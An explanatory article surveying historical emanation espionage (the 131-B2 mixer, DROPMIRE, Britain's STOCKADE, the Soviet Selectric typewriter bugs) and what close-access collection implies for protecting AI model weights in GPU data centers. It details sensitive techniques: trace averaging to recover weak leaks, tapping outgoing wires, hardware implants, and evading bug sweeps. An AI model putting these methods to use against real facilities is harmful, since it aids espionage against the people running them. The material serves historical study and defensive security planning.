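# Close-access requirements in state emanation operations and what they imply for AI data centers

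## Emanations, close access and the four conditions compared

Electronic equipment unintentionally radiates radio waves, puts small disturbances on the wires that run into it, and makes sounds. If such a signal varies with the data inside the machine, someone who records it may be able to work out the data. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets the US government's security vocabulary, defines a compromising emanation as an unintentional signal that would disclose the processed information to anyone who intercepted and analysed it. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of these signals and for the standards that limit them. The *TEMPEST* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, applies the name to their "investigation, study, and control".

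During the Cold War, states read cipher machines and teleprinters through their emanations. Those operations matter again because of a new kind of target, the GPU campus, which is a guarded site of one or more buildings full of AI processors, with its own power and network connections. The processors hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Cold War operations depended on close access, meaning collection that needs people or devices at or near the target, rather than remote collection over a network. Close access includes both an antenna across the street and a microphone inside the cipher room, and a site that rules out one may still be vulnerable to the other.

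### Why a relay gives away a letter

A teleprinter is a simple example of the mechanism. It represents each character as five on-off units, and in 1940s machines each unit was handled by a relay, a switch that an electromagnet pulls shut. When the relay's contacts open or close, the current changes abruptly, often with a spark. The changing current produces changing electric and magnetic fields around the wire, and part of their energy travels away as a radio wave. Nearby cables and pipes pick up some of this energy. The relay also makes an audible click and draws power, which slightly lowers the voltage on the supply line.

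During the Second World War, a researcher at a Bell laboratory was testing a cipher device called the 131-B2 mixer when he noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the machine stepped. According to *TEMPEST*, a declassified history by the US National Security Agency, he examined the spikes and found he could read the message in plain text. The Crypto Museum, which documents historical cipher equipment, explains that the mixer's five relays did not operate at quite the same moment, so the pattern of spikes showed which relays had moved. Engineers later modified teleprinters so that all the relays operated at once and each character produced a single spike. The size of the spike still varied with the character, so analysts could continue to read the text quickly.

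Leakage discloses information only if it differs from one character to another, so a defender has to either keep the signal from getting out or remove the differences. NSA describes a balanced ten-wire system that would have made every character's signal look identical, but nobody could keep it in balance in practice.

Lower voltages helped more. Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a website on the history of the field, credits the US Navy's research laboratory with the breakthrough in 1956, when transistors replaced sparking relays. A 2-volt signal does not carry as far as a 120-volt one, so the leak shrank, but it did not disappear. According to IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security*, an overview from the engineers' professional body, every switching transistor and every transfer on a data bus produces fields that spread beyond the housing. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models,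 contains billions of switching transistors, so it certainly leaks something. It is far less certain how much of that reaches an attacker and how much of it an attacker could interpret.

### Four things an attacker may have to arrange

| Condition | What the attacker must have | Closest relative, which does not count |
|---|---|---|
| A receiver nearby | An antenna or other sensor within range of a signal that crosses open space | Interception of a signal that the target transmits on purpose |
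| An implant | A device or physical modification that the attacker has placed in or beside the target equipment | Software compromise |
| An illuminating transmitter | A radio beam aimed at the target so that the reflection carries information out | Jamming |
| A conductive path out | A wire, pipe or other conductor that carries a leaked signal out of the facility | An ordinary network connection |

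In passive reception, the attacker uses only a receiver. He alters nothing at the target and sends nothing at it. He is limited by the standoff distance, which is the distance between the leaking equipment and the nearest point where he can keep a receiver. NSA put the range of radio leakage at half a mile or more in some cases. Sound is much easier to stop. NSA found that a sheet of paper between a keyboard and the pickup was usually enough to spoil the recording. Highly directional microphones worked at hundreds of feet, but only with an unobstructed path to the equipment. Otherwise the microphone has to be in the same room, and if the attacker plants it there, it is an implant.

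**Implant or software compromise.** Malicious software can copy data out of a machine without anyone going near it. The Committee on National Security Systems has a separate term, computer network exploitation, for collection through computer networks. A change is an implant if someone had to handle the hardware to make it, whether at the site, in the factory or in a shipping depot. If altered firmware (the low-level software inside a device) arrived over a network, it is a software compromise, even if the device then behaves exactly as a physically modified one would. The term "backdoor" doesn't distinguish the two, because the Committee's glossary applies it to any undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system. An attacker can also use software to make a machine radiate on purpose, which requires a software compromise and a nearby receiver but no implant.

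**Illumination or jamming.** Both send radio energy at a target. Jamming drowns out a receiver so that messages fail to arrive. In illumination, the attacker collects the reflected signal and needs the target to keep working normally. Sometimes the reflecting part is a retro-reflector, an implant that has no transmitter of its own but modulates the reflection. Such an operation needs both the implant and the beam. Because illumination requires the attacker to transmit, a defender may be able to detect it. The published NSA history contains a section headed "Flooding", almost all of which the agency withheld. The word could refer to illumination, but the heading alone is weak evidence.

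**Conductive path or network connection.** One copper cable can be both. A firewall can block the data that the equipment is designed to send, and encryption can protect it, but the cable can also carry a small stray voltage that no firewall inspects, even when all of the official traffic is properly encrypted. In 1951 the CIA was experimenting with the same 131-B2 mixer and reported reading plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Power cables and water pipes also conduct but have no network function, so a building with no outside network connection still has a conductive path in its power feed. Optical fibre is a network connection that conducts no electrical leakage, which is why IEEE lists fibre converters among the countermeasures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories that expect attack by the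 most capable states, also treats the two separately. It requires the protected network to be cut off from all outside networks, and has separate requirements for radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning.

### The sorting rule

A condition counts as required only if the operation would have failed without it, and one operation can require several.

According to NSA, an eavesdropper could use an ordinary telephone in a cipher room as a microphone if someone had bugged it or left it off the hook. Both cases require a conductive path, because the sound leaves along the telephone line, but only the bugged telephone requires an implant. Suppose a team reads a machine's radio leakage from across the street and also taps its power line. If the radio signal alone was enough, the operation required only a nearby receiver, not the tap.

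Every operation ends at a receiver, but a receiver counts as "nearby" only if it had to be within range of a signal in open space. A tap on a wire a quarter of a mile away is classed only under the conductive path.

The rule's weakness is that it depends on whether the operation could have succeeded without a given condition, and documents that list what a team installed seldom include that information. Where the evidence leaves this open, it shows only that the operation used the condition, not that it required it.

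### Distance, noise and repetition

In the near field, close to a source, most of the energy in the electric and magnetic fields flows back into the circuit on every cycle. Farther out, in the far field, the energy travels away as a radio wave. For a source much smaller than the wavelength, the boundary lies at roughly the wavelength divided by 2π, which is about 5 centimetres at 1 gigahertz and nearly 500 metres at 100 kilohertz.

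This matters because fields fade much faster in the near field. Well inside it, their strength falls with about the cube of the distance. A slow fluctuation in a power supply can therefore be strong a metre from the rack and practically absent at the fence, unless a wire takes it there. (A full rack or a long cable is not a small source, so the 2π rule is only a rough guide for real sites.)

In the far field, the power that a receiver collects follows the inverse-square law:

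P_received = P_emitted × G × A / (4πd²)

Here d is the distance, A is the effective area of the receiving antenna, and G describes how strongly the source radiates in the receiver's direction. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power. Moving from 25 metres to 250 metres leaves a hundredth, a loss of 20 decibels. Metal enclosures provide tens of decibels of attenuation, according to IEEE. A 40-decibel shield weakens the signal as much as a hundredfold increase in distance would, provided that its door is closed. The law describes one-way travel through open space. Walls weaken the signal further, and the strength of a reflected signal falls with the fourth power of distance when the attacker's transmitter and receiver are together. A signal on a wire does not spread out in all directions, which is consistent with NSA's figure of a mile or more along conductors.

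Whether an eavesdropper can recover a signal depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, not just on received power. This ratio is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything else in the same frequency band, including the receiver's own thermal noise, broadcast stations and other machines. An early US policy, from around 1951, told signals-intelligence stations either to control a zone of 200 feet around their cipher rooms, which weakens the signal, or to run at least ten teleprinters at once, which adds noise. Stations could also apply for a waiver. NSA concedes that the 200 feet was "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone the agency thought most stations could maintain, and was not based on any measurement of a safe distance.

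An attacker can recover some of the lost signal-to-noise ratio by averaging. If a device repeats the same computation N times, the attacker can record the leakage during each run, align these recordings, called traces, in time, and average them. The signal is the same in every trace, so averaging preserves it, while the power of the random noise falls to 1/N. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore rises by a factor of N. Under the inverse-square law, a receiver ten times farther away needs about a hundred times as many traces for the same result.

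That relationship holds only if the signal repeats, the traces line up accurately, and the noise differs from run to run. A teleprinter message was normally sent once, so an eavesdropper had to be able to read each spike the first time. Model weights are easier to target in this respect because they stay fixed from one request to the next. But the inputs change with each request, and the leakage mixes information about the inputs with information about the weights.

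### What weights are, and why a state might want them

The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the US research institute RAND, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. A GPU server normally keeps them in storage until the model runs, then loads them into memory next to the GPU, whose compute cores fetch them for each calculation. Encryption can protect the weights in storage and in transit, but Thiergart and colleagues note that data is unencrypted in the cores and in the accelerator's memory during computation, which is also when the circuits leak signals.

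A state that obtained the weights would benefit from the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing without having to repeat it. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), theft could erase years of technological advantage, and the thief could remove the model's safeguards. There is clear demand for the capabilities of American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six firms of training their own models on the outputs of American ones, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Such training does not require access to the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

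## Listening without touching the target: nearby antennas and outgoing wires

Two of the four conditions, a nearby receiver and a conductive path out, do not require the attacker to alter the target. Most of the published figures on both come from defenders who attacked their own machines, and only a few come from hostile operations. A defender's test can show that a signal was readable at a given distance. It is weaker evidence that a spy could have read it, because the testers chose their own position, did not need to hide and could check their results against the original messages.

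### Tests of reception through the air

When Bell reported the spikes from its 131-B2 mixer to the US Army's Signal Corps, its officers doubted that anyone could exploit them in the field. According to NSA, they told Bell to prove it. The Signal Corps ran a cryptocenter, where staff enciphered and deciphered messages, on Varick Street in New York. Bell's engineers set up in a building across the street, about 80 feet (24 metres) away, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75% of the plain text that the centre had been processing.

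The engineers worked from outside the building on traffic from an active cryptocenter, which answered the officers' main doubt. But Bell had supplied the mixer and knew how it worked, an advantage that a foreign service might have lacked. NSA remarks that few have since matched the engineers' speed. Boak (1973), in lectures for NSA staff on communications security, added that analysts could by then sometimes work even faster, by amplifying an intercepted signal and feeding it straight into a teletypewriter that printed the message in real time.

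Bell then built a modified mixer with shielding and filters. The Signal Corps turned it down because the enclosure trapped heat and made the controls hard to reach, and because every mixer in the field would have had to be sent back for rebuilding. Instead it advised commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. The demonstration that prompted this advice had been carried out from outside that 50-foot radius.

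The range of the leakage depended heavily on the machine. Boak thought an ordinary teletypewriter or mixer without suppression was hard to exploit much beyond 200 feet. The intelligence historian Aldrich writes that cipher machines and their accessories radiated plain text up to 200 yards, a problem that led Britain to set up a separate agency for communications security. The worst was the Flexowriter, an automatic electric typewriter that US intelligence agencies were considering as a standard input and output device for their computers. According to Boak, testers in the field could typically read it at more than 1,000 feet, and sometimes at 3,200 feet, even in a very noisy electrical environment.

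Magnetic fields were much less of a problem. The coils that pull relays shut produce them, and a loop antenna can pick them up, but Boak said that even strong ones disappear within about 30 feet. That fits the steep decline of near fields with distance.

The low-voltage circuits that the US Navy's laboratory introduced in 1956 also greatly shortened the range of radio leakage. NSA used them in several hundred mixers, along with a little shielding and filtering. Boak reported that components whose signals had been theoretically exploitable at half a mile were now undetectable beyond 20 feet. But communicators feared that low voltages would make their equipment unreliable, so NSA kept a high-voltage option on several machines. In the end, almost all installations were made without full suppression, including those in the intelligence-reporting network over which NSA had the most control.

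The distances for the suppressed mixer and the Flexowriter differ by a factor of 160. Any estimate of a safe distance therefore has to start with measurements of the actual equipment, and none of these figures applies to GPUs, which laboratories have tested separately. Boak warned that even five copies of the same machine might radiate at different frequencies and strengths, and that a single machine could change from day to day with the humidity or the wear on its contacts. This variation is a problem both for a defender who has tested one sample and for an eavesdropper who has practised on his own copy.

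### Antennas near real targets

A hostile team also has to get close and stay there. Boak called this extremely difficult and often dangerous, and pointed out that equipment small enough to carry in unnoticed was unlikely to be very sensitive. There is little public evidence of anyone doing it.

In 1962 an officer of a small US intelligence detachment in Japan was routinely inspecting the area within 200 feet of its cryptocenter. A hospital controlled by the Japanese government stood across the street, perhaps 100 feet away. The officer noticed a carefully concealed dipole under the eaves of a carport at the side of the hospital. The dipole, a simple antenna made of two straight conductors, had wires leading through the cinder-block wall. He reported it, and counter-intelligence staff tried to watch the carport overnight, but by the next day the antenna had gone. Of the many television antennas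 on the roof, one pointed straight at the cryptocenter and the rest pointed towards Tokyo.

Boak's account is almost word for word the same as NSA's, so the two count as one source. Neither records who installed the antennas, how long they had been in place or where the wires led. There is no evidence that the eavesdroppers recovered any messages. The dipole was most likely there for collection, since it was concealed and disappeared overnight. The purpose of the rooftop antenna is less clear, because it could have been a misaligned television antenna. The case is good evidence that someone thought the position worth having, but not of what a receiver there would have obtained.

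The hospital was also inside the 200-foot zone that stations were supposed to control under US policy. The detachment could walk around the outside of the hospital, but it had no authority over a Japanese government building. If the Japanese government was responsible, which NSA does not claim, this was an example of host-state advantage, the access a state has to a target on its own territory through utilities, customs, neighbouring buildings and local labour.

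### What the DROPMIRE documents establish

The United States had the same advantage over foreign missions in Washington. The best-documented modern case of a state collecting emanations from office equipment appears under the label DROPMIRE in NSA documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The documents conflict on whether anyone had to touch the target.

*New NSA Leaks Show how US is Bugging its European Allies* (MacAskill and Borger, 2013) described DROPMIRE as a bugging method. The newspaper Dawn quoted the phrase "implanted on the Cryptofax at the EU embassy, DC" from a 2007 document and said it apparently referred to a bug inside a commercial encrypted fax machine. The embassy used the machine to send cables to foreign ministries in European capitals. The document is a single slide, which the Snowden Archive's catalogue record, *DROPMIRE*, describes as extensively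 redacted.

NSA's *Close Access SIGADS* (2010), a leaked list of collection targets and methods, gives two definitions of DROPMIRE, and neither involves an implant. One is "passive collection of emanations using an antenna". The other is collection from laser printers by "purely proximal access", with an emphatic note that this is not implanted. The list has three entries for the EU embassy in Washington. One is for DROPMIRE, and the other two, under different labels, are for collection from implants and for an implant on the local computer network.

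The slide also contains a noisy image of some printed text. *Eavesdropping a fax machine* (2013), a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains how an unmodified fax machine's emissions could have produced it. Many fax machines print with a laser, which scans the page line by line and switches on or off wherever white meets black. Each switch sends a sudden current through the laser's power cable, which emits an electromagnetic click. An eavesdropper whose receiver has enough bandwidth can record the clicks and arrange them line by line into a picture.

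The letters on the slide have bright vertical edges and hardly any horizontal ones. As the laser crosses the upright of a letter E, it switches at each edge, so the upright shows up, but along a horizontal bar it doesn't switch until the end, so most of the bar is missing. A transmitter wired to the machine's internal data could have sent a clean copy of the page, so the noise and the missing bars are evidence against that kind of bug.

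They don't rule out every physical change. Light Blue Touchpaper estimated that the purely passive signal would be hard to receive beyond a few metres, or perhaps a few tens of metres, without an enormous antenna. The NSA might have altered the wiring to make the machine leak more strongly, hidden a relay nearby that recorded the clicks and retransmitted them, or illuminated the machine with microwaves.

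Some evidence supports illumination. The CTX4000 is a portable radar in a leaked NSA equipment catalogue, and *CTX4000* (2014), a blog post that reproduces the entry, lists DROPMIRE among the radar's primary uses. The radar can recover information that would otherwise be difficult or impossible to collect, but it has to transmit to do so, which is hard to reconcile with the word "passive".

The documents would be consistent if DROPMIRE referred to pages recovered from the leakage of a printer or fax machine, and NSA used more than one technique to recover them. The 2010 definitions would then describe a version that required only a nearby receiver, but they do not establish that a receiver alone produced the 2007 image. The documents show that NSA used, or planned to use, a nearby receiver against the EU embassy, but not whether the operation also required an implant or a beam.

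### How plain text gets onto an enciphered line

By 1951 the US services had largely forgotten the Varick Street experiment. Most of the people involved had returned to civilian life, and the wartime files had been dispersed or destroyed. The CIA then rediscovered the problem on the signal line of the same model of mixer. It read plain text at a quarter of a mile, more than sixteen times the distance across Varick Street. This too was an experiment on American equipment. NSA gives no figure for how much of the text the CIA recovered.

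The finding may seem paradoxical because the signal line carries the enciphered message, which should be safe for anyone to read. The mixer enciphers the message by combining each on-off unit with a unit of secret key, sending "on" (1) if the two differ and "off" (0) if they match. If five units of the message are 1 0 1 1 0 and the key is 0 1 1 0 1, the line carries 1 1 0 1 1. Without the key, this reveals nothing about the message.

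To perform the combination, though, the mixer has to handle the plain text electrically. A relay that responds to the message draws current in the same box as the relay that drives the outgoing line. If the two share a power supply, the first relay slightly lowers the voltage available to the second. If their wires run side by side, a changing current in one induces a small voltage in the other. Either way, the voltage on the outgoing line has three parts:

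v(t) = c(t) + ε p(t) + n(t)

Here c(t) is the enciphered signal, p(t) is the plain-text signal, ε is the small fraction of p(t) that leaks across, and n(t) is noise. The machines of the period used pulses of 60 or 120 volts. A hypothetical leak of one part in a thousand would add 60 millivolts to a 60-volt pulse. A change that small doesn't affect the teleprinter at the far end, because it only detects whether each unit is on or off.

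An eavesdropper also works out which enciphered pulses the machine meant to send, then subtracts their ideal shape from his recording, which leaves ε p(t) + n(t). If the leak is strong enough compared with the noise, he can read the message from this remainder. He doesn't need to break the cipher or have the key, so a stronger cipher would not prevent this.

The subtraction is never perfect, because real pulses vary in shape for reasons unrelated to the message. Sometimes, however, the variation leaks information about the plain text. If the supply voltage sags whenever a plain-text relay closes, the next enciphered pulse may come out slightly late or small. Boak called examining such irregularities "fine structure analysis".

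Boak worried most about enciphered signals that went to a radio transmitter. The leak could then "hitchhike" on the transmission and, in theory, travel as far as the message did. The eavesdropper would no longer need close access and could work in a well-equipped laboratory at home. US listening stations collected samples of American cipher transmissions for several years to look for such leaks. As of 1973, Boak knew of no proven case in which one had put operational traffic at risk.

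NSA showed in one test that a leak can pass through a channel built for something else. Staff placed a small cipher device, the KL-15, a few feet from the handset of a secure telephone at Fort Meade in Maryland. They recorded the sound of its keys from another handset in a laboratory about 25 miles away, and each key had its own recognisable signature. The telephone system encrypted the sound in transit, so a tap between the two phones would have been useless, but anyone listening at the far end would have heard the keys after decryption. Encryption protects a leak only if the leak enters the channel before encryption and the attacker has no access to the decrypted side.

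### STOCKADE

The best-known operation of this kind is Britain's STOCKADE. According to Crypto Museum, MI5, the domestic security service, and GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, began it jointly in 1960 and exploited compromising emanations on the cables of French cipher machines. The target was the French embassy in London, whose telex line carried faint traces of plain text alongside the enciphered messages. In a passage quoted in *spycatchers relevance in 2014* (2014), Peter Wright, the MI5 scientist who worked on the operation, wrote that the two agencies read France's high-grade cipher traffic into and out of the embassy for nearly three years.

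Wright's claim about incoming messages is plausible. When an embassy receives a message, its machine turns the cipher back into plain text, and the relays or other parts that handle the plain text can leak just as they do when it sends one. Whether they leak onto an outside line depends on the wiring. The personal review *Book Review* evidently refers to this operation when it describes "faint cleartext echoes" from cipher machines that their users hadn't sufficiently isolated.

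David Anderson, in the *Literary Review*, places the operation in the early 1960s, when Britain was first considering membership of the European Economic Community. France was already a member, so its diplomatic traffic would obviously have interested British negotiators.

Almost everything in this account comes from Wright's memoir, *Spycatcher*. The reviews, the blog post and the short histories repeat him, so their agreement adds little. The British government fought the book in the courts, and The National Archives' *the spycatcher affair* describes the dispute reaching New Zealand's Court of Appeal in 1988, the year after publication. A legal fight over secrecy doesn't confirm that each story in the book is true. Coldspur's *HASP*, a long post on an intelligence history blog, calls Wright's testimony on another matter, a Soviet agent's radio transmissions, dubious.

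The technical claim is better supported than the details of the operation. The CIA had read plain text from a signal line nine years earlier, and Boak described the same mechanism in classified lectures fourteen years before *Spycatcher* appeared. His statement that NSA had no proven case doesn't contradict Wright, because it concerned American traffic and machines. But neither source corroborates the three years of access or the amount of French traffic that Britain read.

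If Wright's account is accurate, STOCKADE required a conductive path but no device in the cipher machine. This distinguishes it from ENGULF, an earlier British operation that used the sound of an Egyptian cipher machine. Britain also had the host-state advantage, because the French line had to run through London to reach the outside world and the Post Office, a government department, ran the telephone network.

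### Why a wire reaches farther

A wire keeps a signal from spreading out as it does in open air, but the signal still loses energy, mainly as heat in the metal and insulation. It loses roughly the same fraction in every metre, so the loss in decibels is proportional to the length of the wire. In open air, the loss in decibels instead grows by the same amount each time the distance doubles.

The table compares the extra signal loss when an eavesdropper moves from 24 metres, the width of the gap at Varick Street, to three more distant points. The two cable figures are illustrative. The first might fit a good cable carrying a slow signal, but the same cable would lose more at higher frequencies.

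| New distance | Open air | Wire losing 2 dB per km | Wire losing 20 dB per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m (about a quarter of a mile) | 24 dB | 0.8 dB | 7.5 dB |
| 1,600 m (about a mile) | 36 dB | 3 dB | 32 dB |
| 2,400 m | 40 dB | 5 dB | 48 dB |

At a quarter of a mile, the signal's power has fallen by a factor of more than 250 in open air, while the low-loss wire has lost less than a fifth of the signal. On the lossier wire, the advantage is gone by 2,400 metres, where the signal has fallen further than it would have in open air. The table also leaves out the signal's starting strength, which matters because only part of the leak gets onto the wire.

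Tapping an outgoing wire helps most with slow signals. A teleprinter of this era sent only tens of units a second, and the slow part of its signal hardly radiates, because a source the size of a desk is a very poor antenna at low frequencies. The same signal can travel easily along a telephone pair. A wire also passes through walls that would weaken a radio wave, and it often continues to a place where the attacker can work undisturbed. The attacker still has to reach the wire, which may be easy for the local telephone company and very hard for a foreign team on a guarded site.

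Equipment along the line can help or hinder an eavesdropper. A simple amplifier strengthens the leak along with the intended signal. A regenerative repeater detects each pulse and sends a new one, which removes small voltage variations, though some timing variations may survive. A tap close to the target, before any repeater, may therefore succeed where one farther along the line would record nothing useful.

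### Filters, separate wiring and optical fibre

The useful electricity on a power line arrives at a single low frequency, 50 or 60 hertz. A low-pass filter can let that frequency through while a coil impedes faster fluctuations and a capacitor diverts them to ground. It works well against the sharp spikes a relay produces when it switches.

Power lines are harder to protect when the leak is slow. NSA found that the voltage on the power lines of rotor cipher machines, which encipher with turning wheels, fluctuated with the number of wheels moving, an effect it called power line modulation. Engineers tried different batteries and motor generators, in which a motor drives a generator that powers the machine, so the machine needs no direct wire to the mains. NSA judged none of these experiments very successful.

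Signal lines are harder to filter than power lines. The line must carry the enciphered pulses, and the plain text comes at the same rate, so the two occupy many of the same frequencies. A filter that removed the whole leak would remove the message too. Boak presented this to his audience as an open problem. Even so, NSA reported that the filters it installed after the CIA's discovery dealt "pretty well" with conducted signals from the 131-B2, perhaps because much of that machine's leakage was in its sharp spikes. Leaks had turned up at frequencies from almost zero to the gigahertz range, and a filter that covered all of them was large, heavy and expensive.

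Separate wiring keeps the leak from reaching the outgoing line. Under the American scheme, *red* circuits carry classified plain text, and *black* circuits are all the others, including those that lead to the outside world. Installers keep the two as far apart as they can, because the voltage one wire induces in another falls with distance. They also give all the red circuits a common ground, isolated from any other ground.

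The ground matters because current has to return to its source. *US Navy Teletype Equipment and Emanations Security*, a page on the history of naval radio, gives the current in a military teletype loop as 60 milliamperes. If a red and a black circuit share a return wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohm, each pulse on the red side produces 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006 volts, or 6 millivolts, across that wire. The black circuit picks up this voltage even if the two circuits are far apart everywhere else. Giving each circuit its own return removes this route.

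In the equation for the outgoing line, separation reduces ε across a wide range of frequencies, and a filter then removes as much of the rest as the intended signal allows. But separation depends on care throughout the building, since one badly placed cable or overlooked water pipe can reconnect what the designers kept apart. Boak thought rewiring an existing installation this way was extremely difficult and costly. The services also had tens of thousands of older machines, many of them commercial teletypewriters that NSA had not designed.

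Optical fibre gives more protection because it conducts no electrical leakage. The light in it does not pick up magnetic fields from neighbouring cables, and the fibre does not share a ground with them. This removes the route by which the CIA read the 131-B2, as long as the cable has no metal armour or strengthening wire running through the wall.

The fibre can still carry the leak in its light. A converter at the end of the fibre turns electrical pulses into flashes, and if a stray voltage changes the flashes' brightness or timing, they carry a trace of it, as the enciphered pulses did on the telex line. A converter that regenerates each pulse from a clean clock and a steady power supply should remove nearly all of this trace. The leak may still escape along the converter's power cable unless the power supply is filtered or isolated.

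## Implants placed inside or beside the target equipment

Filters, shielding and separate wiring deal with signals that a machine gives off by accident. They offer much less protection against an attacker who has handled the machine, because he could have added his own sensor and a transmitter designed to reach him.

The best-documented case is the Soviet bugging of IBM Selectric typewriters. In 1984 NSA found implants in 16 of them from the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The search was called Project GUNMAN, and people now also use that name for the bugs. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki 2012), an NSA history that draws on interviews with the searchers, is the fullest account. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug* adds a mechanical reconstruction based on comparing the published X-rays with an ordinary Selectric, though some of it is admittedly guesswork.

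### How the bug read a character

A Selectric prints with a ball that has letters embossed on its surface. Each key moves a particular combination of six metal arms, which tilt and turn the ball until the right letter faces the paper. Each arm either moves or stays still, so every key has its own six-unit on-off pattern. This pattern works like a teleprinter's five-unit code, except that it is mechanical.

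Soviet engineers replaced the six arms with non-magnetic copies, each with a strong magnet in its tip. They also replaced a full-width support bar with a hollow one that held the electronics. According to Crypto Museum, the X-ray shows six magnetic sensors in the bar, one next to each tip. When a key moved an arm, the magnet moved with it and the sensor registered the change through the aluminium.

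The Soviets created a magnetic signal inside the typewriter, picked it up a few millimetres away and sent the result out by radio. The bug would therefore have worked however well IBM or the State Department had suppressed the typewriter's own compromising emanations.

The electronics reduced each six-unit pattern to a four-bit word, which lost information. The ball on most of the machines carried 88 characters, half of them typed with the shift key, so there were 44 positions to distinguish. Four bits allow only 16 different words, so nearly three positions shared each word on average. Maneki does not explain how the Soviets assigned the words. Crypto Museum suggests that the most common letters each had their own word and the rarer ones shared, which would let a reader work out most of the text from context.

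The bug also missed the space bar, tab, shift and backspace, as well as the hyphen, which sits at the ball's resting position. NSA's analysts used the laws of probability to work out how the Soviets had probably recovered the text. Their work is good evidence that the text was recoverable, but they reconstructed the method from the hardware, and Maneki cites no Soviet transcripts.

The bug's buffer held eight four-bit words, or 32 bits, and when it was full the bug sent them in one short radio burst. A typist who struck five characters a second would have filled it about every 1.6 seconds. With so little memory, the bug could not keep a day's typing for someone to collect later, so anything it sent while nobody was receiving was lost.

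### Power, remote control and the listening post

NSA identified five versions of the bug. Three ran on batteries and two on the typewriter's mains supply. This table combines Maneki's shipping dates with Crypto Museum's breakdown of the Leningrad machines.

| Shipped | Destination | Bugged typewriters | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Moscow | 1 | Battery |
| April 1977 | Moscow | 2 | Battery |
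| April 1977 | Leningrad | 2 | Battery |
| November 1977 | Moscow | 1 | Mains |
| February 1982 | Moscow | 5 | Mains |
| March 1982 | Leningrad | 1 | Battery |
| January 1984 | Moscow | 4 | Mains |

The bugging operation went undetected for about eight years, but ten of the 16 machines arrived in 1982 or later, and four had been in Moscow for only about six months when NSA found the first bug.

A battery-powered bug needed no connection to the typewriter's electrical parts, which made it harder to find, but its battery would eventually run out. Later battery versions had a test point under a screw, where someone with a probe could check the voltage. An agent inside the building might have used it to service the bugs, but it might equally have been meant for a last check before delivery. Maneki reports no indication that any American was involved. The mains-powered versions didn't depend on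 a battery and could also signal whether the typewriter was on.

The Soviets could switch the bugs on and off by remote control. This required only a brief radio command sent into the building, whereas an illuminating beam must stay on for as long as the attacker wants to read the target.

The implant transmitted its bursts at around 30, 60 or 90 megahertz, and in some versions part of the typewriter's linkage served as the antenna. Crypto Museum points out that the heavy aluminium casing would have limited the range, so it infers that the receiver was very close to the embassy, or even near the room with the typewriter. There are no published measurements of the signal's range.

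There is some physical evidence of a receiver inside the building. In 1978 US security officers found an antenna in a disused chimney of the embassy. *KGB Eavesdropping Pervasive, Persistent* (Gillette, 1987) reported that the antenna could be raised and lowered, evidently to scan different floors, and that its cables ran through a hidden tunnel to a nearby apartment building. According to Crypto Museum, the antenna was cut for 60 and 90 megahertz, two of the three bands the bugs used. In its view, the early battery-powered bugs relied on this antenna, while the later mains-powered ones may have transmitted strongly enough to reach the listening post directly.

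CBS Evening News' *Electronic Spy Operation* (1985) also linked the antenna to an earlier version of the typewriter operation. But Maneki writes that the US intelligence community never determined the antenna's purpose, and the press reports Gillette surveyed were divided over whether it collected signals from the typewriters or activated dormant bugs. The matching frequencies make the link likely. If the link is real, the early bugs needed a receiver within the embassy's walls and a cable running from it to the outside.

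Gillette wrote instead that each key press sent a distinctive signal down the typewriter's power cable and into the building's wiring. NSA's account is more credible, because its engineers took the bugs apart and found radio transmitters, and because a bug that stored eight characters at a time would not have sent a signal at every key press. Crypto Museum also considers transmission over the power lines very unlikely, since the embassy's lines had filters.

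### When the Soviets had the typewriters

Maneki concludes that Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while the typewriters were with Soviet customs, before they reached the embassy or consulate. NSA's engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour per machine. Crypto Museum puts the whole job at under an hour, including unpacking and repacking.

The Americans had made the job easier by shipping the typewriters through ordinary channels with office furniture, while equipment for handling classified information went by special courier. According to Crypto Museum, the KGB could have recognised the typewriters most worth bugging by their TEMPEST modifications, which were meant to stop them leaking signals.

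The exact location of the tampering is uncertain. Crypto Museum mentions Poland as well as Moscow. Officials told Gillette that it probably happened on the way from Western Europe, and one of his sources said that a West European shipping firm in which the Soviet Union had a controlling interest had briefly held the machines. In 1985 officials told CBS Evening News that they did not know exactly how the Soviets had done it.

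The FBI tried to establish from inventories when each typewriter had arrived, where it had stood and who had used it, but both posts routinely destroyed their records every two years, and no one can now say which officials' letters the Soviets were reading. Maneki's history nonetheless gives month-by-month shipping dates, which come from earlier NSA analyses of the find. She does not say how the analysts arrived at them. The dates help show the order in which the versions appeared, but not when anyone opened a particular machine.

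### Why earlier sweeps found nothing

American inspection teams swept the embassy, often with equipment from the 1950s. They used spectrum analysers, which show how much radio energy is present at each frequency. An older analyser scanned frequencies one at a time and kept no record of earlier readings, so it detected a signal only if the signal was being transmitted when the analyser reached its frequency.

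Some hypothetical numbers show how easily a burst could slip through. Suppose the bug transmits for 10 milliseconds every 1.6 seconds, and the analyser spends 10 milliseconds of each sweep on the right frequency. The two overlap in any given sweep with a probability of

(10 + 10) / 1,600 = 1.25%,

or about once in 80 sweeps. Even then, the operator would have to notice a blip that vanished at once. This also assumes that someone was typing. An inspection at night, with the typewriters idle, would have found nothing at all.

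The Soviets had also chosen frequencies in the same band as their television stations, so a burst was hard to pick out beside a strong broadcast, and they could switch the bugs off when an inspection team was nearby. Maneki thinks newer analysers, which could add up energy over time, might have caught the signal, but only with luck.

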